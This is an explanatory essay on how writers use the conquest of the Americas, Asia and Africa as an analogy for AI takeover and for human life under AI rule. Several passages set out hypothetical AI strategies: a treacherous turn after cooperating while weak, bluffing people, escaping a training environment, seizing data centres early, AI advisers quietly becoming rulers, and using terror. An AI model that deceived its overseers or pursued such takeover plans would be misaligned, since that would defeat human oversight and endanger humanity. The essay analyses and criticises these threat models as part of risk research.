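# The European-contact analogy in arguments about AI risk: its uses and its critics

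## What the analogy says and how it entered the debate about AI

The European-contact analogy compares the arrival of a very capable AI to the arrival of European colonisers among the peoples of the Americas, Africa, Asia and Australia from the fifteenth century on. It appears often in writing about AI risk. The AI takes the place of the Europeans, and humanity as a whole, including the colonisers' descendants, takes the place of the peoples they met. The AI is usually a superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, and it is usually misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its makers or humanity would want it to have.

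In the takeover use of the analogy, writers argue that an AI with few resources could gain control of the world, as a few hundred soldiers, far from home, gained control of empires of millions. In the custody use, writers look at the loss of land, institutions and political voice that followed, and try to picture how people would live if they survived under an AI's control. James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026), an essay that pairs thirteen dangers of superintelligence with historical cases, contains both uses within a few paragraphs. For takeover, Miller cites the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru and the Portuguese trading empire. For custody, he cites Australia, where British settlers treated Aboriginal values and institutions as negligible, and the partition of Africa, where European states drew borders with little regard for the societies inside them.

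Three commanders recur when writers apply the analogy to AI takeover. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and two years later attacked the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, with an army in which Indigenous allies outnumbered Spaniards by at least eighty to one. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a time of plague and civil war, and took the emperor Atahualpa hostage; the Spanish needed another forty years to complete their control. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, had by 1513 carried out a plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. These figures come from *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, an essay by Daniel Kokotajlo for the research group AI Impacts, who warns that he is not a historian. As Winter notes in *Conquest*, the Dominican priest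 Bartolomé de Las Casas described massacres by Cortés in Mexico and by Pizarro in Peru as early as 1542.

Evidence for one use of the analogy need not support the other. The British in Australia met small, dispersed communities, so that case bears on how a stronger power treats a weaker one but says little about how a small force defeats a large society. Albuquerque wanted ports and had no plan to rule the empires behind them, so his success is evidence about what a small force can do but poor evidence about life under its rule. Someone who concludes that smallpox decided the war in Mexico has a reason to doubt the takeover use, but no reason to think better of how the Spanish governed afterward.

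### Illustration, existence proof, probability

Arguments that use the analogy can differ in how much they rely on the history, as well as in what they aim to show. A past case can simply illustrate an idea, or it can help to estimate a probability. It can also serve as an existence proof, which shows that something is possible but not how often it happens.

In an invented example, a firm of three people opens an office in a fishing town, and a councillor fears that it will end up owning most of the boats. She tells the council about a port down the coast where three brothers did exactly that. If she only wants her colleagues to picture the danger, a story from a novel would serve. If she wants to refute a colleague who thinks it impossible, the brothers must be real and must have started about as small as the new firm. One such port is enough, even if newcomers went bankrupt in many others.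 But if the brothers bought their boats cheaply after a storm had ruined every other owner, their success shows only that three people can do this after such a storm. To say how likely the outcome is, the council would need a list of small firms that have set up in ports, including those that went bankrupt, and some reason to think that the new firm belongs on it. The councillor would still not know whether the brothers paid their crews decently, which is the custody question on a small scale.

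Kokotajlo (2020) uses three conquests mostly to show that a small force can "occasionally" conquer large parts of the world quickly. He adds that the cases are suggestive but prove nothing about AI. They show that people have done this to other people, but whether an AI could do it depends on whether it would have whatever made those conquests possible.

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, is one of the few writers who have tried to estimate the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI) using history. He collects reference classes, sets of past events to which the arrival of superhuman AI might belong, and counts how often events in each class ended in catastrophe. His six classes include the rise of new species, past inventions and defective products, but not colonial conquest. Depending on how one combines and interprets them, the estimated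 chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Freitas-Groff acknowledges the complaint that such forecasting becomes "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the cases that suit it. He replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that one can at least see which classes a high or low estimate depends on.

A list of successful conquests cannot show how often contact leads to conquest, because it leaves out the cases that ended differently. In a comment on the essay, Miller agreed that including successful defences would have made his own collection stronger.

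### Butler, Wells and Hawking

People imagined machines ruling over humans well before anyone built a computer, and one early version came from colonial New Zealand. Samuel Butler, later a well-known satirist, farmed sheep there, in Canterbury (*A Prophet Among the Machines*, Evening Post, 1935). He obtained Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived, according to the chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin*. On 13 June 1863 the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". In it, Butler argues that people are building their own successors and will one day be to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man".

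Butler expects the machines to be kind masters because they will depend on people to feed them, repair them and build new ones, just as people treat livestock well because they depend on it. This reassurance holds only while the dependence lasts, and Butler concedes that machines may eventually learn to reproduce by themselves, though he thinks this is a long way off. He closes by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine. Although he wrote as a settler on colonised land, he compares humans in the machines' keeping to livestock and makes no comparison with the people the settlers had displaced. He reworked the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), where, as Osborne notes, it became the chapter on the "Book of the Machines".

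H. G. Wells compared a Martian invasion to European colonisation in *The War of the Worlds* (1898). Early in the novel, the narrator asks readers not to judge the invaders too harshly and reminds them that European immigrants had exterminated the Tasmanians within fifty years. (Wells was wrong about the extermination. Colonisation killed most Aboriginal Tasmanians, but their descendants live in Tasmania today.) Wells's first readers lived at the centre of the largest empire of the time, and he put them in the position of the people that empire had overrun.

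Later in the book, an artilleryman predicts that once the fighting stops, the Martians will keep people in roomy cages, feed and breed them, make pets of some and train others to hunt those who escape. He thinks many of the captives will be quite glad of it after a while. This is nearly the custody use of the analogy, except that the details again come from how people keep animals. Wells mixes comparisons to animals with comparisons to colonized peoples, mentioning the bison and the dodo in the sentence before the Tasmanians.

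The analogy moved from Martians to real policy through the search for extraterrestrial life. In a television documentary in April 2010, the physicist Stephen Hawking said that a visit by aliens would probably go as Columbus's landing had gone for the Native Americans, which, as Heussner (2010) quoted him for ABC News, "didn't turn out well". He said much the same in another documentary in 2016, as National Geographic (2018) reported. Hawking also said that we need only look at ourselves to see how intelligent life might develop into something we would not want to meet. This uses human history as evidence about how intelligent beings in general behave, not just as an illustration, though the evidence comes from only one species.

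*The Enigma of Contact* (2010), a post on the interstellar exploration site Centauri Dreams, called such historical analogies inevitable on the day the American press reported the remark. In *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* (2017), the astronomer Wright and the anthropologist Oman-Reagan are more critical. They point out that both hopeful and fearful forecasts of alien contact tend to rely on popular versions of human history that are already partial and politicised. They also suggest that fear of alien colonists may come from the same outlook as the wish to colonise space. Others have since made a similar criticism of the fear of AI.

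Hawking also co-wrote the article that applied the alien comparison to AI. In *The Independent*, Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek (2014) asked what people would do if a superior alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades. Humanity would hardly reply that it would leave the lights on, they wrote, yet that was more or less its attitude to AI. They were criticising complacency in the face of a warning. They did not mention Columbus or conquest, or claim anything about what the aliens would do. According to Cambridge's Faculty of Philosophy (2014), Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark all sat on the advisory board of the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which the article lists among the few institutes doing serious research on the problem.

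By 2014 Hawking had compared aliens to Columbus and, with his co-authors, AI to aliens. Soon afterwards, the astrophysicist Mario Livio (2015) remarked in *Intelligent Machines* that Hawking's two fears, taken seriously, could imply that people should neither look for advanced civilisations nor try to build superior AI. Kokotajlo's 2020 essay compared AI directly with the conquistadors, without the aliens. He was probably not the first to do so, since he credits the basic idea to a reader's comment signed JoshuaFox.

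### Conquistadors and chimpanzees

The colonial analogy often appears beside a comparison between humans and other species. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) argues that humans control the fate of chimpanzees mainly because humans are more intelligent, since they are not stronger. Chimpanzees able to choose whether to build humans should therefore have been careful about doing so, and humans should likewise be careful about building agents more intelligent than themselves. Russell calls his version the "gorilla problem", and the researcher Richard Ngo calls his the "second species argument".

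Carlsmith calls this argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate, so greater intelligence does not by itself bring control. Human control over other species is also limited, and it is debatable whether intelligence best explains the control humans do have. A single human without education or tools would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Carlsmith gives the most weight to the fact that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the process that produced humans, whereas people will control many aspects of the process that produces AI. He does not think this removes the worry, because having that control does not settle whether it will be adequate.

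The numbers depend heavily on how much weight one gives the animal case. Freitas-Groff's estimates of the share of species that die out because a newly capable species appears range from zero to 67 per cent, with an arithmetic mean of 6.69 per cent and a geometric mean of 0.524 per cent. Freitas-Groff concludes that the more one relies on what humans did to animals, the more one should worry about AI.

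Unlike the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, the colonial comparison involves two groups with the same kind of brain. If Cortés had an edge over the Aztecs, it came from equipment, experience, allies, disease or luck, so the case cannot show that greater intelligence wins. It may show that a much smaller gap than the one between humans and chimpanzees is sometimes enough, which is the lesson Kokotajlo draws. Miller goes further and reasons that an AI would have better prospects than Cortés because its lead over people in foresight would be far larger than his over the Aztecs. That inference works only if foresight was a large part of why Cortés won.

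The colonial cases suit the custody use of the analogy better than the chimpanzee comparison does, because colonised peoples, unlike chimpanzees, could make treaties, play one power off against another, and leave accounts of how they lived under foreign rule. But Carlsmith's main objection applies to both comparisons. The Aztecs did not make the Spaniards, and chimpanzees did not make humans, whereas the companies that build AI systems decide how to train them and what to connect them to.

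## The conquistadors as evidence that a small force can take over

In his essay for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo argued against a view of power he had heard from several people who think about AI risk, two of whom he later named as his colleague Katja Grace and the AI researcher Paul Christiano. As he understood it, nobody can take over the world without having more power than the rest of the world combined. An entity could get there by starting very strong, as a large state does, or by growing much faster than everyone else for a while. An AI in a laboratory starts with almost nothing. It might grow fast enough if it alone went through a runaway burst of self-improvement, but on this view many groups will probably make such progress at about the same time, so that none gets far ahead.

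In a cruder version, which Kokotajlo calls "the China argument", China is far more capable than any single person and still cannot take over the world, so an AI would need to be vastly more capable than any person before it could. He thinks this rests on a mistaken picture of how conquests happen. He offers three counterexamples, any one of which would be enough to refute that picture.

### Three conquests

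Cortés sailed to Mexico without permission. He brought about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and he destroyed his ships so that nobody could turn back. On the way to Tenochtitlan, an island city of more than 200,000 people, he fought some peoples and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor, Moctezuma, received him warily. Cortés took Moctezuma hostage in his own palace and ruled the city through him.

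The governor whom Cortés had defied then sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés left 200 men to guard the emperor, marched to the coast with the rest, beat the newcomers in a surprise attack and enlisted the survivors. By the time he got back, the city was in revolt. Moctezuma died (murdered by the Spaniards, according to Kokotajlo), and Cortés and his men fought their way out at night with heavy losses. They took shelter in Tlaxcala, an enemy of the Aztecs, and from there Cortés launched a general uprising while smallpox spread through the country. For the final assault in May 1521 he had about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous allies. The defenders had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors and 400 boats.

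Cortés started with a tiny force and assembled a large one on the way, so by the last battle the two sides were roughly similar in size. Grace and Christiano's condition, as Kokotajlo reports it, did not hold when Cortés landed in 1519 but came close to holding for his coalition in 1521. This is enough for the argument about AI, because the worry is about a system that starts small.

Pizarro reached the Inca emperor Atahualpa just after Atahualpa had defeated his brother in a civil war. Atahualpa let him approach because Pizarro promised that he came in peace, with gifts and useful information. When they met, the Spaniards fired on the emperor's retinue and seized him. His army nearby backed away, probably out of confusion and fear for the emperor's life. Pizarro gave orders through his captive for months, then killed him, allied with some of the Inca generals to take the capital, Cuzco,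 and ruled through puppets. One of these puppets, Manco Inca, escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the city.

Albuquerque's case is in some ways stronger evidence than the others. In 1506, only eight years after the first Europeans had sailed round Africa into the Indian Ocean, he helped the Portuguese king plan to seize its main ports and shut everyone else out of the trade. His opponents had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did. Plague and civil war played no part in his success. Portuguese ships, armour and cannons were better in some respects, but Kokotajlo does not think they were dramatically better, and since many of the battles took place on land, superior ships cannot fully explain his success. The case is weaker evidence in that Albuquerque had more support from home than the others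 and never tried to rule the empires he fought.

Kokotajlo anticipates the objection that he picked three men, Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque, who happened to be lucky. He grants that history is full of astonishing conquerors, but replies that these three came from one small region within a generation and that dozens of lesser conquistadors followed them. He knew only of Cortés and Pizarro on the morning he began writing. He predicted that similar stories must have happened elsewhere at about that time, and found Albuquerque's after about twenty minutes of searching. This is better than choosing a case to fit a finished theory, but he was searching for another success, so the search would not have turned up failures.

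In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk and discussion from June 2020, a listener asked Kokotajlo about failed expeditions. He answered that perhaps six to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little, and died of starvation or something similar. Cortés and Pizarro nearly ended the same way. He thought some attempts on India had probably failed too, but he did not know. The American failures he had in mind are weak evidence against his argument, because most of those parties never found an empire to attack.

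### What a conqueror can do without

Kokotajlo attributes the conquistadors' success to strategic and diplomatic skill as well as technology. Horses, steel and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but armoured men still died and powder was scarce. Kokotajlo asks readers to imagine that Cortés had found 500 local warriors, given them all his equipment, trained them to use it expertly and gone home. Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. He guesses that they would have lacked the Spaniards' strategic and diplomatic skill, which came from practice. Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century taking ports and building forts along the coast of Africa.

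Kokotajlo later found some support for this in Japan. When an American fleet under Matthew Perry arrived in the 1850s to force the country open, Japan faced a technology gap that he thinks was at least as large as Mexico's, but it avoided conquest and modernised. The Japanese had followed events abroad through Dutch and Chinese visitors to Nagasaki, and the Dutch had warned them that Perry was coming. Kokotajlo correctly predicted, before checking, that Japan's ruler had kept well away from the Americans. He admits that greater unity among the Japanese or less greed among the Americans might also explain the outcome.

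From the three cases, Kokotajlo concludes that a conqueror can do without four things people tend to assume it needs, one of which is resources. Neither Spain nor Portugal fought at close to full strength, and Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had. Kokotajlo treats the expeditions almost as private ventures that conquered states. Since they succeeded largely through diplomacy, he suggests imagining a war between humans and other humans who have AI advisers, instead of the usual war between humans and robots. In his scenario, the side with AI advisers wins, but by the end of the conflict the advisers have somehow become the real rulers and use the people who obey them to suppress everyone else.

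His "somehow" leaves the hardest step unexplained, and the Tlaxcalans' experience suggests one possible explanation. They had good reasons to fight Tenochtitlan, and the Spaniards needed them while the war lasted. Once the city had fallen, the Spaniards needed them much less, and the Tlaxcalans had no other power of that size to turn to. People who rely on an AI to defeat their rivals could similarly remove everyone who might have helped them against the AI.

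A conqueror also does not need an overwhelming advantage. In Albuquerque's case the two sides had fairly similar technology, and the conquistadors were only human, so they cannot have been much more cunning than their enemies. Kokotajlo infers that an AI takeover would not require swarms of self-replicating nanobots, and perhaps no new physical technology at all. Better software for piloting drones, aiming missile defences, breaking into computers, analysing intelligence and spreading propaganda might be enough. The AI would not need unlimited powers of persuasion, only about the same advantage in skill over its opponents that Cortés had over his.

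No AI would have experience of conquest, but Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might bring the same benefits. He adds that if the conquistadors had no advantage in skill, his conclusion becomes stronger, because they won with even less. That follows only if nothing else replaces skill as the explanation for their victory. If smallpox or the ambitions of local allies explain it, as several critics believe, the Spaniards won with help that an AI might not get.

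Kokotajlo also thinks a conqueror can start out ignorant. Cortés knew almost nothing about the Aztecs beyond rumours of a rich empire, and two years later he ruled it. Kokotajlo compares him to an AI that works out that it is in a training environment, breaks out knowing only a few general facts about its makers, and learns the rest later. This point matters less for the language models that companies have built since then, because they learn from an enormous quantity of human writing. Such a system would begin with far more knowledge of its opponents than Cortés had of his.

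Kokotajlo was most astonished that the conquistadors succeeded while fighting among themselves. Cortés had to defeat troops sent to arrest him, Pizarro fought a civil war against other conquistadors in the middle of the conquest, and Albuquerque took Malacca against the orders of a Portuguese rival and eventually lost his post to intrigues at home. Kokotajlo expects that AIs could likewise conquer the world while competing fiercely with each other. He asks why no local ruler played the Spaniards off against one another and won. He credits the Spaniards' cunning in part, but mostly "other things", and says they were presumably united in the ways that mattered. He does not explain when infighting is fatal and when it is harmless, so it is hard to tell which kind rival AIs would have.

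### How a small advantage grows

In the talk, Kokotajlo modelled military takeover as a form of diplomacy, in which the conqueror persuades people to obey partly by winning battles and partly by offering a better Schelling point than its rivals. A Schelling point is a choice that people settle on because they expect others to settle on it too. A village that expects its neighbours to side with Cortés has a reason to side with him, whatever it thinks of him. The conqueror can beat its rivals one at a time, and each victory brings allies for the next.

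Kokotajlo had also been looking for a number to express how far an army's real strength can exceed its strength on paper. Shown a list of the conquistadors' assets, he would have guessed that they could beat a force ten times their size, yet they defeated empires about ten thousand times bigger. Someone in the discussion replied that there is no such fixed number, and compared conquest to wealth. The richest people are not a million times cleverer, harder working or luckier than average. They are good enough to keep running a business that can grow to the size of the world market. If each conquest likewise makes the next one easier, then once a force passes some threshold, how far it gets depends mainly on how much there is to conquer. Kokotajlo agreed and dropped the idea of a fixed number.

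A seemingly trivial advantage can decide the outcome if it turns a shrinking force into a growing one. A force of 500 that doubles with every victory passes 100,000 after eight victories. If it instead loses a tenth of its men in each victory and recruits nobody, about 215 are left after eight. Which of these happens could depend on whether a few towns join after the first battle.

Another participant asked why, if conquering one region makes it easier to conquer the next, nobody has ever ruled the whole world. Kokotajlo answered that nobody owns all the money either, although having money makes it easier to get more. Empires become harder to hold as they grow, because messages travel further, people speak more languages, and rulers lose the cohesion that a strong enemy gives them. Another contributor estimated that large empires before the industrial age levelled off at around 60 million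 people. The Mongols reached about 110 million and split in a war of succession within a generation. The cases therefore support the claim that a small force can take a large region, but no force has gone on to take the world, so Kokotajlo has to argue for that step separately.

### Treachery, bluff and surprise

Writers on AI risk use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "treacherous turn" for what happens when an AI cooperates while it is weak, then turns on people once it is strong enough to win. Good behaviour during the weak phase is therefore no evidence of good intentions. Kokotajlo counts Cortés and Pizarro as historical precedents for such a turn, but does not think Albuquerque behaved the same way.

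Spain's treatment of its allies fits the definition best. The Spaniards made treaties with them while they needed their warriors, then broke those treaties after the war to take control of the whole region. Atahualpa's capture was a different kind of betrayal, since Pizarro struck while he was still vastly outnumbered and relied on surprise. His example suggests that a weak party may also strike early if it can get close to one person or system on which everything else depends. This matters for AI because people are often reassured that a system would have to become very powerful before a betrayal made sense.

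The conquistadors bluffed as well. All three benefited from claiming to represent a mighty state that would soon send more men, and Cortés did so while the men on their way had orders to arrest him. Kokotajlo imagines an AI similarly telling people that its recommendations serve everyone, that this will be obvious in hindsight, and that every future AI will recommend the same, so they must either get along with it or give up using AI altogether. The claim about future AIs might be true, though not because the recommendations are good.

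In the discussion of the talk, one participant drew on Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* to suggest another reason for such successes: the Spaniards could do things outside their opponents' frame of reference, such as inviting an emperor to talk and then kidnapping him. An AI might have the same advantage on a larger scale if it could think of moves no human would consider. Another participant objected that the Incas understood deception well and that European kings walked into ambushes too. This participant also rejected Diamond's idea that writing made the difference, since Pizarro was illiterate and the Aztecs had writing. That left the explanation Kokotajlo had already offered, that the Spaniards had been through first contacts before and the Incas had not.

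Kokotajlo's explanation supports a more modest lesson about AI than Diamond's. The Incas could have guarded against the kidnapping if they had known what happened in Mexico thirteen years earlier. People who worry about AI have thought a good deal about treacherous turns and are in that respect better prepared than Atahualpa was, but they could still fail to recognise a betrayal in time.

### Rivals in a hurry

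Some writers on AI have drawn a further comparison from the rivalry between conquistadors. European power in the Americas was growing, and the Aztecs had little chance in the long run against a determined colonising effort. Cortés took a gamble that he could easily have lost. He might have had much better odds if he had waited, but someone else might then have got there first.

Suppose that several AIs with different goals are each slowly gaining on humanity, and that a few lightly defended data centres would give a decisive lead to whichever AI takes them first. An AI that seizes them now starts a war with humans that it may be too weak to win, but if it waits to grow stronger, a rival may take them. The AI that expects to fall behind has the most reason to move early, especially if it has human allies to make up for its weakness. The first AI to attempt a takeover may therefore do so too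 soon, and humans may defeat it.

This reasoning is more hopeful than most uses of the analogy, but it also suggests a motive for the AI to be cruel. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, Miller's collection, includes "carefully calibrated terror and torture" among the methods by which Cortés won. He needed wavering peoples to submit, and terror was one way to make them. An AI that depended on human cooperation and was unsure of winning might have a similar need, unlike one that could easily overpower humanity. The same weakness would give it a reason to keep promises to those who helped it, to attract more helpers. If this is right, individual people could be in the most danger while humanity as a whole still has a chance.

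The argument assumes that several AIs with conflicting goals exist at once, that some of them expect to lose ground, and that none gets far ahead of the others. If a single system improved so quickly that it had no rivals, it could wait until it was sure of winning.

### From trading company to government

Unlike the conquistadors, the British East India Company set out to trade, but it became the government of much of India by a route that may be closer to what an AI would follow. The turning point was the Battle of Plassey in Bengal in 1757. The Company's directors wanted profits and had little wish to get involved in local politics, but its commander, Robert Clive, made a secret deal with Mir Jafar, who led the army of Bengal's ruler, the Nawab. A large part of the army followed Mir Jafar and did not fight, and Clive's much smaller force won.

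The victory brought the Company about £2.5 million and Clive £234,000. The Company later gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes on behalf of the Mughal emperor, which gave it the money for a larger army. Kokotajlo, who also uses Plassey as an example, suspects that the Company's technological lead over the Nawab was smaller than the Spaniards' lead over the Aztecs and Incas. If so, the deal with Mir Jafar must explain a larger share of the result.

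Miller uses the East India Company as a template for AI systems that people adopt to run logistics, trade or finance. A system that came to manage the flow of information and money that a society depends on could end up in control without anything that looked like a coup. The Company had its own soldiers, revenue and laws long before Britain formally ruled India. Clive, like Cortés, exceeded his instructions. The Company's directors profited from what he did, so they had little reason to stop him, and an AI company whose system made it very rich might be in the same position.

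Many of Miller's other cases lie outside the European encounter with the Americas and Asia, including the Norman conquest of England and the Manchu conquest of China. In the Manchu case, a Ming general let the Manchus through the Great Wall to help him fight a rebel army, and after helping him they kept Beijing. Miller compares this to an AI that people put in charge during an emergency and cannot remove afterwards. Such cases are evidence against the suspicion that the sixteenth-century Iberian conquests were a fluke, because outsiders with a modest edge took over larger societies in other centuries too.

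Some cases on Miller's list, which he wrote with extensive help from an AI, don't help the takeover argument. Napoleon and Bismarck began with large states behind them, so their success is little evidence of what small forces can do. Napoleon also fell to a coalition, and Julius Caesar to assassins. Miller reads both as signs that stopping such people takes extreme effort, but they are equally evidence that others can sometimes stop them.

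### How large the gap has to be

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also use the Aztecs as an example in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), but to make a point about foresight. Their best guess is that a superintelligence would attack with technology that people did not know was possible. "It'd be like the Aztecs facing down guns," they write in a passage that Transformer's *Book Review* reproduces. They compare asking exactly how an AI would defeat humanity to asking an Aztec general in 1500 to describe the weapon that would beat him.

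Guns are an odd example for Yudkowsky and Soares to choose as military history. Kokotajlo says the Spaniards' guns were primitive and took two minutes to reload, and that the Spaniards did most of their fighting with swords. Many of them even swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. Guns do suit Yudkowsky and Soares's purpose, since nothing in the Aztecs' experience could have led them to expect such weapons. But Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that surprising technology has usually decided meetings between groups at different technological levels. Albuquerque's wars do not fit that pattern well, because his enemies knew about cannons and sometimes had more of them.

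The two arguments assume gaps of very different sizes between AI and humans. Yudkowsky and Soares assume an AI so far ahead that its methods would be incomprehensible. *We'd Lose*, the online supplement to the chapter on the conflict in their *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the chapter addresses the complaint that they are imagining impossible science-fiction technology. Kokotajlo avoids that complaint by assuming much less. He thinks an AI could take over if it were as far above the most brilliant people as they are above the average person. He considers this gap not very big, though surely bigger than the one between the conquistadors and the people they conquered. The blog Cold Takes likewise sets aside the usual story about superintelligence and discusses what would happen if AI systems with human-like abilities in research and planning worked together against humanity.

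As Kokotajlo reads him, Carlsmith puts the chance of a takeover at only 40 per cent even after a misaligned AI has escaped, sought power and done a trillion dollars' worth of damage. Kokotajlo thinks this is too low because Carlsmith underrates what a modest advantage can do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the researcher Carl Shulman also discussed the comparison in a 2023 interview, spending eleven minutes on "Human vs AI colonizers" just before they turned to the probability of an AI takeover.

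In one imagined case, an AI takes control of North Korea and uses it as a base for conquering the world. Sceptics expect the United States and China to crush it, since for some years an army designed by an AI would have better drones and rockets but would not look fundamentally different from other armies. Those who cite the conquistadors reply that, on paper, the Spanish army did not look fundamentally different from the Aztec one either. Both consisted mainly of men on foot with shields and hand weapons, and a seemingly minor advantage was enough for the Spanish to win.

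In the talk, Kokotajlo gave an example of what such an advantage might be today, a rifle with a camera that fires only when the bullet will hit. A soldier could wave it in the general direction of an enemy or hold it out from behind a wall. The rifle is a good example of a small improvement with large effects. But as he mentioned, the American military was already looking into the idea, so its soldiers would be much less surprised by the rifle than the Incas were by Pizarro's guns.

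## Colonised peoples as a picture of human life under AI

Writers who use colonial history to picture how people might live if an AI took control and many of them survived have reached very different conclusions. Some expect humanity to survive with no say in its own future. Others take hope from peoples whom stronger societies have left alone. Another argument, from economics, is that a ruler who cared nothing for its subjects would still do better to tax them than to plunder them. Much depends on what the AI would want from people, and the hardest case for all these views is an AI that wants nothing.

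### Survival without a say

In *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, Miller compares the British settlement of Australia to an AI gradually taking over key resources and institutions, until human interests are "as politically irrelevant as those of indigenous communities within colonial empires". Even if the AI were not hostile, people's wishes would stop mattering because nobody could enforce them. A town council might still vote every year to clean up the river, while the AI running the waterworks ignored the vote.

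In the partition of Africa, Miller's other example, the conquerors dealt mainly with one another. When European governments met in Berlin in the winter of 1884–85 to agree on rules for claiming territory, no African ruler took part. Miller compares these governments to a single misaligned AI that carves up the Earth's land and computing power, with local values counting for "almost nothing". The example fits a world with several AIs better. The European powers kept one another in check partly by sharing out Africa, which is a warning to anyone who hopes that powerful AIs would protect people by keeping one another in check.

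In *Domination*, Matthew Butterick fears a similar loss of control, though he makes no colonial comparison. He expects a dominating AI to depend on people for tasks such as keeping the power grid running, and therefore to avoid provoking them. It would hand out benefits, as authoritarian rulers do, and people would end up as "domesticated animals grazing in its pasture". Unlike Miller, he allows that they might be quite comfortable.

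Butterick's AI keeps people alive because it needs them. Miller describes a grim life under AI but assumes that people would survive, without explaining why the AI would keep them alive. Colonisers had several reasons to do so. In much of Africa they wanted workers and taxpayers as well as territory. They had laws, consciences and critics at home, they could not control every place they claimed, and the people who lived there hid, fought and bargained for better terms. Settlers in Australia wanted the land above all, and they killed or drove out many of the people on it. An AI that wanted only land would have the settlers' motive, perhaps without any of the limits on what they could do.

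### Peoples left alone

The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, live by hunting and gathering and have killed outsiders who came too close. India governs the island and could easily take the land, which others could use. It gets nothing from the Sentinelese, yet it forbids outsiders to go there. In discussions of AI, some people offer this as a picture of a tolerable future, in which a vastly stronger power respects a weaker people's wish to be left alone. Others reply that such a future would not be very kind, because the Sentinelese live without modern medicine, and an AI that treated humanity the same way might let people die of diseases it could cure.

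Britain wanted land elsewhere in the same archipelago and founded a penal settlement there in 1858. Disease and violence reduced the Great Andamanese, who lived there, from a few thousand people to a few dozen. The Sentinelese show that a strong power can leave a weak one alone, but few peoples have been left alone, and it helped the Sentinelese that outsiders had little interest in their island.

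Reservations are a more common example of conquerors leaving room for the conquered, and some shrank when the land became valuable. In an 1868 treaty, the United States recognised the Black Hills of Dakota as part of a reservation for the Sioux. An army expedition reported gold there in 1874, and in 1877 Congress took the hills. The government had been willing to leave the Sioux the land while it gave up little by doing so. Anyone who hopes that an AI would likewise leave room for humanity has to show that the AI would give up little by doing so, and that this would not change.

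In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt tries to estimate how much an AI would give up by keeping humans alive. He assumes that an AI in full control would expand industry very fast, and that side effects such as boiling the oceans would kill everyone unless the AI took care to prevent it. These precautions would probably delay expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Since the AI could eventually use the resources of a large part of the universe, Greenblatt estimates that the delay would lose it well under a billionth of everything it would ever have. An AI that cared only very slightly about human survival might therefore still accept the delay.

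How well people lived would depend on how much of its resources an AI used to keep them alive. Keeping the Earth in good condition would take the most, though Greenblatt thinks even that would probably take less than a billionth. An AI could save a little by wrecking the planet and keeping people in shelters. It could save still more by scanning their brains and running them as computer programs, which might take a trillionth. So an AI could care just enough to keep people alive and still take away nearly everything they lived among, much as if it had moved them to a very small reservation.

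Training might have left the AI with some concern for people, or someone else might offer it something in return for keeping them alive. Greenblatt mentions aliens that the AI might meet later and "acausal" trade, in which two parties who cannot communicate each predict what the other would do and act as if they had made a deal. These are strange reasons to rely on, and nothing in colonial history resembles acausal trade. But outsiders did sometimes restrain colonisers, as when missionaries and reformers at home pressed governments to protect people they would never meet.

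Paul Christiano reached similar figures in a comment on Soares's (2023) essay *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and people spend much more than that on causes such as protecting the environment and honouring gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He saw no good reason to be confident that an AI would care even less about the civilisation that made it.

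Some optimists add that humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, and humans do care a little about weaker creatures. Pessimists answer that this kindness came from accidents of human evolution, such as living among relatives and depending on favours. Optimists reply that AI training might also favour kindness, since companies train their systems on human writing and reward them for being helpful. With only one example, neither side can show whether kindness is common among intelligent beings.

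Europeans also had this small kindness, and it did not save the Great Andamanese or the Sioux's claim to the Black Hills. This weakens Greenblatt's argument less than it seems to, because the Europeans involved would have had to give up a much larger share of what they had than the argument assumes. A government in London could have spared a stretch of Australian pasture without noticing the loss, but a settler who wanted to graze his sheep there would have lost most of his living, and a slight concern for the inhabitants was not enough to outweigh that. The hopeful argument therefore holds only if whoever decides has to give up a tiny share of what they have.

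Greenblatt describes a similar problem for AIs. If several AIs were racing to expand and could not agree to slow down, one that delayed for a month could lose a large part of its share. An AI that placed little value on the distant future would also see a month's delay as a large loss. And an AI might care slightly about people but never act to save them, just as large organisations rarely pursue very minor goals outside their main work.

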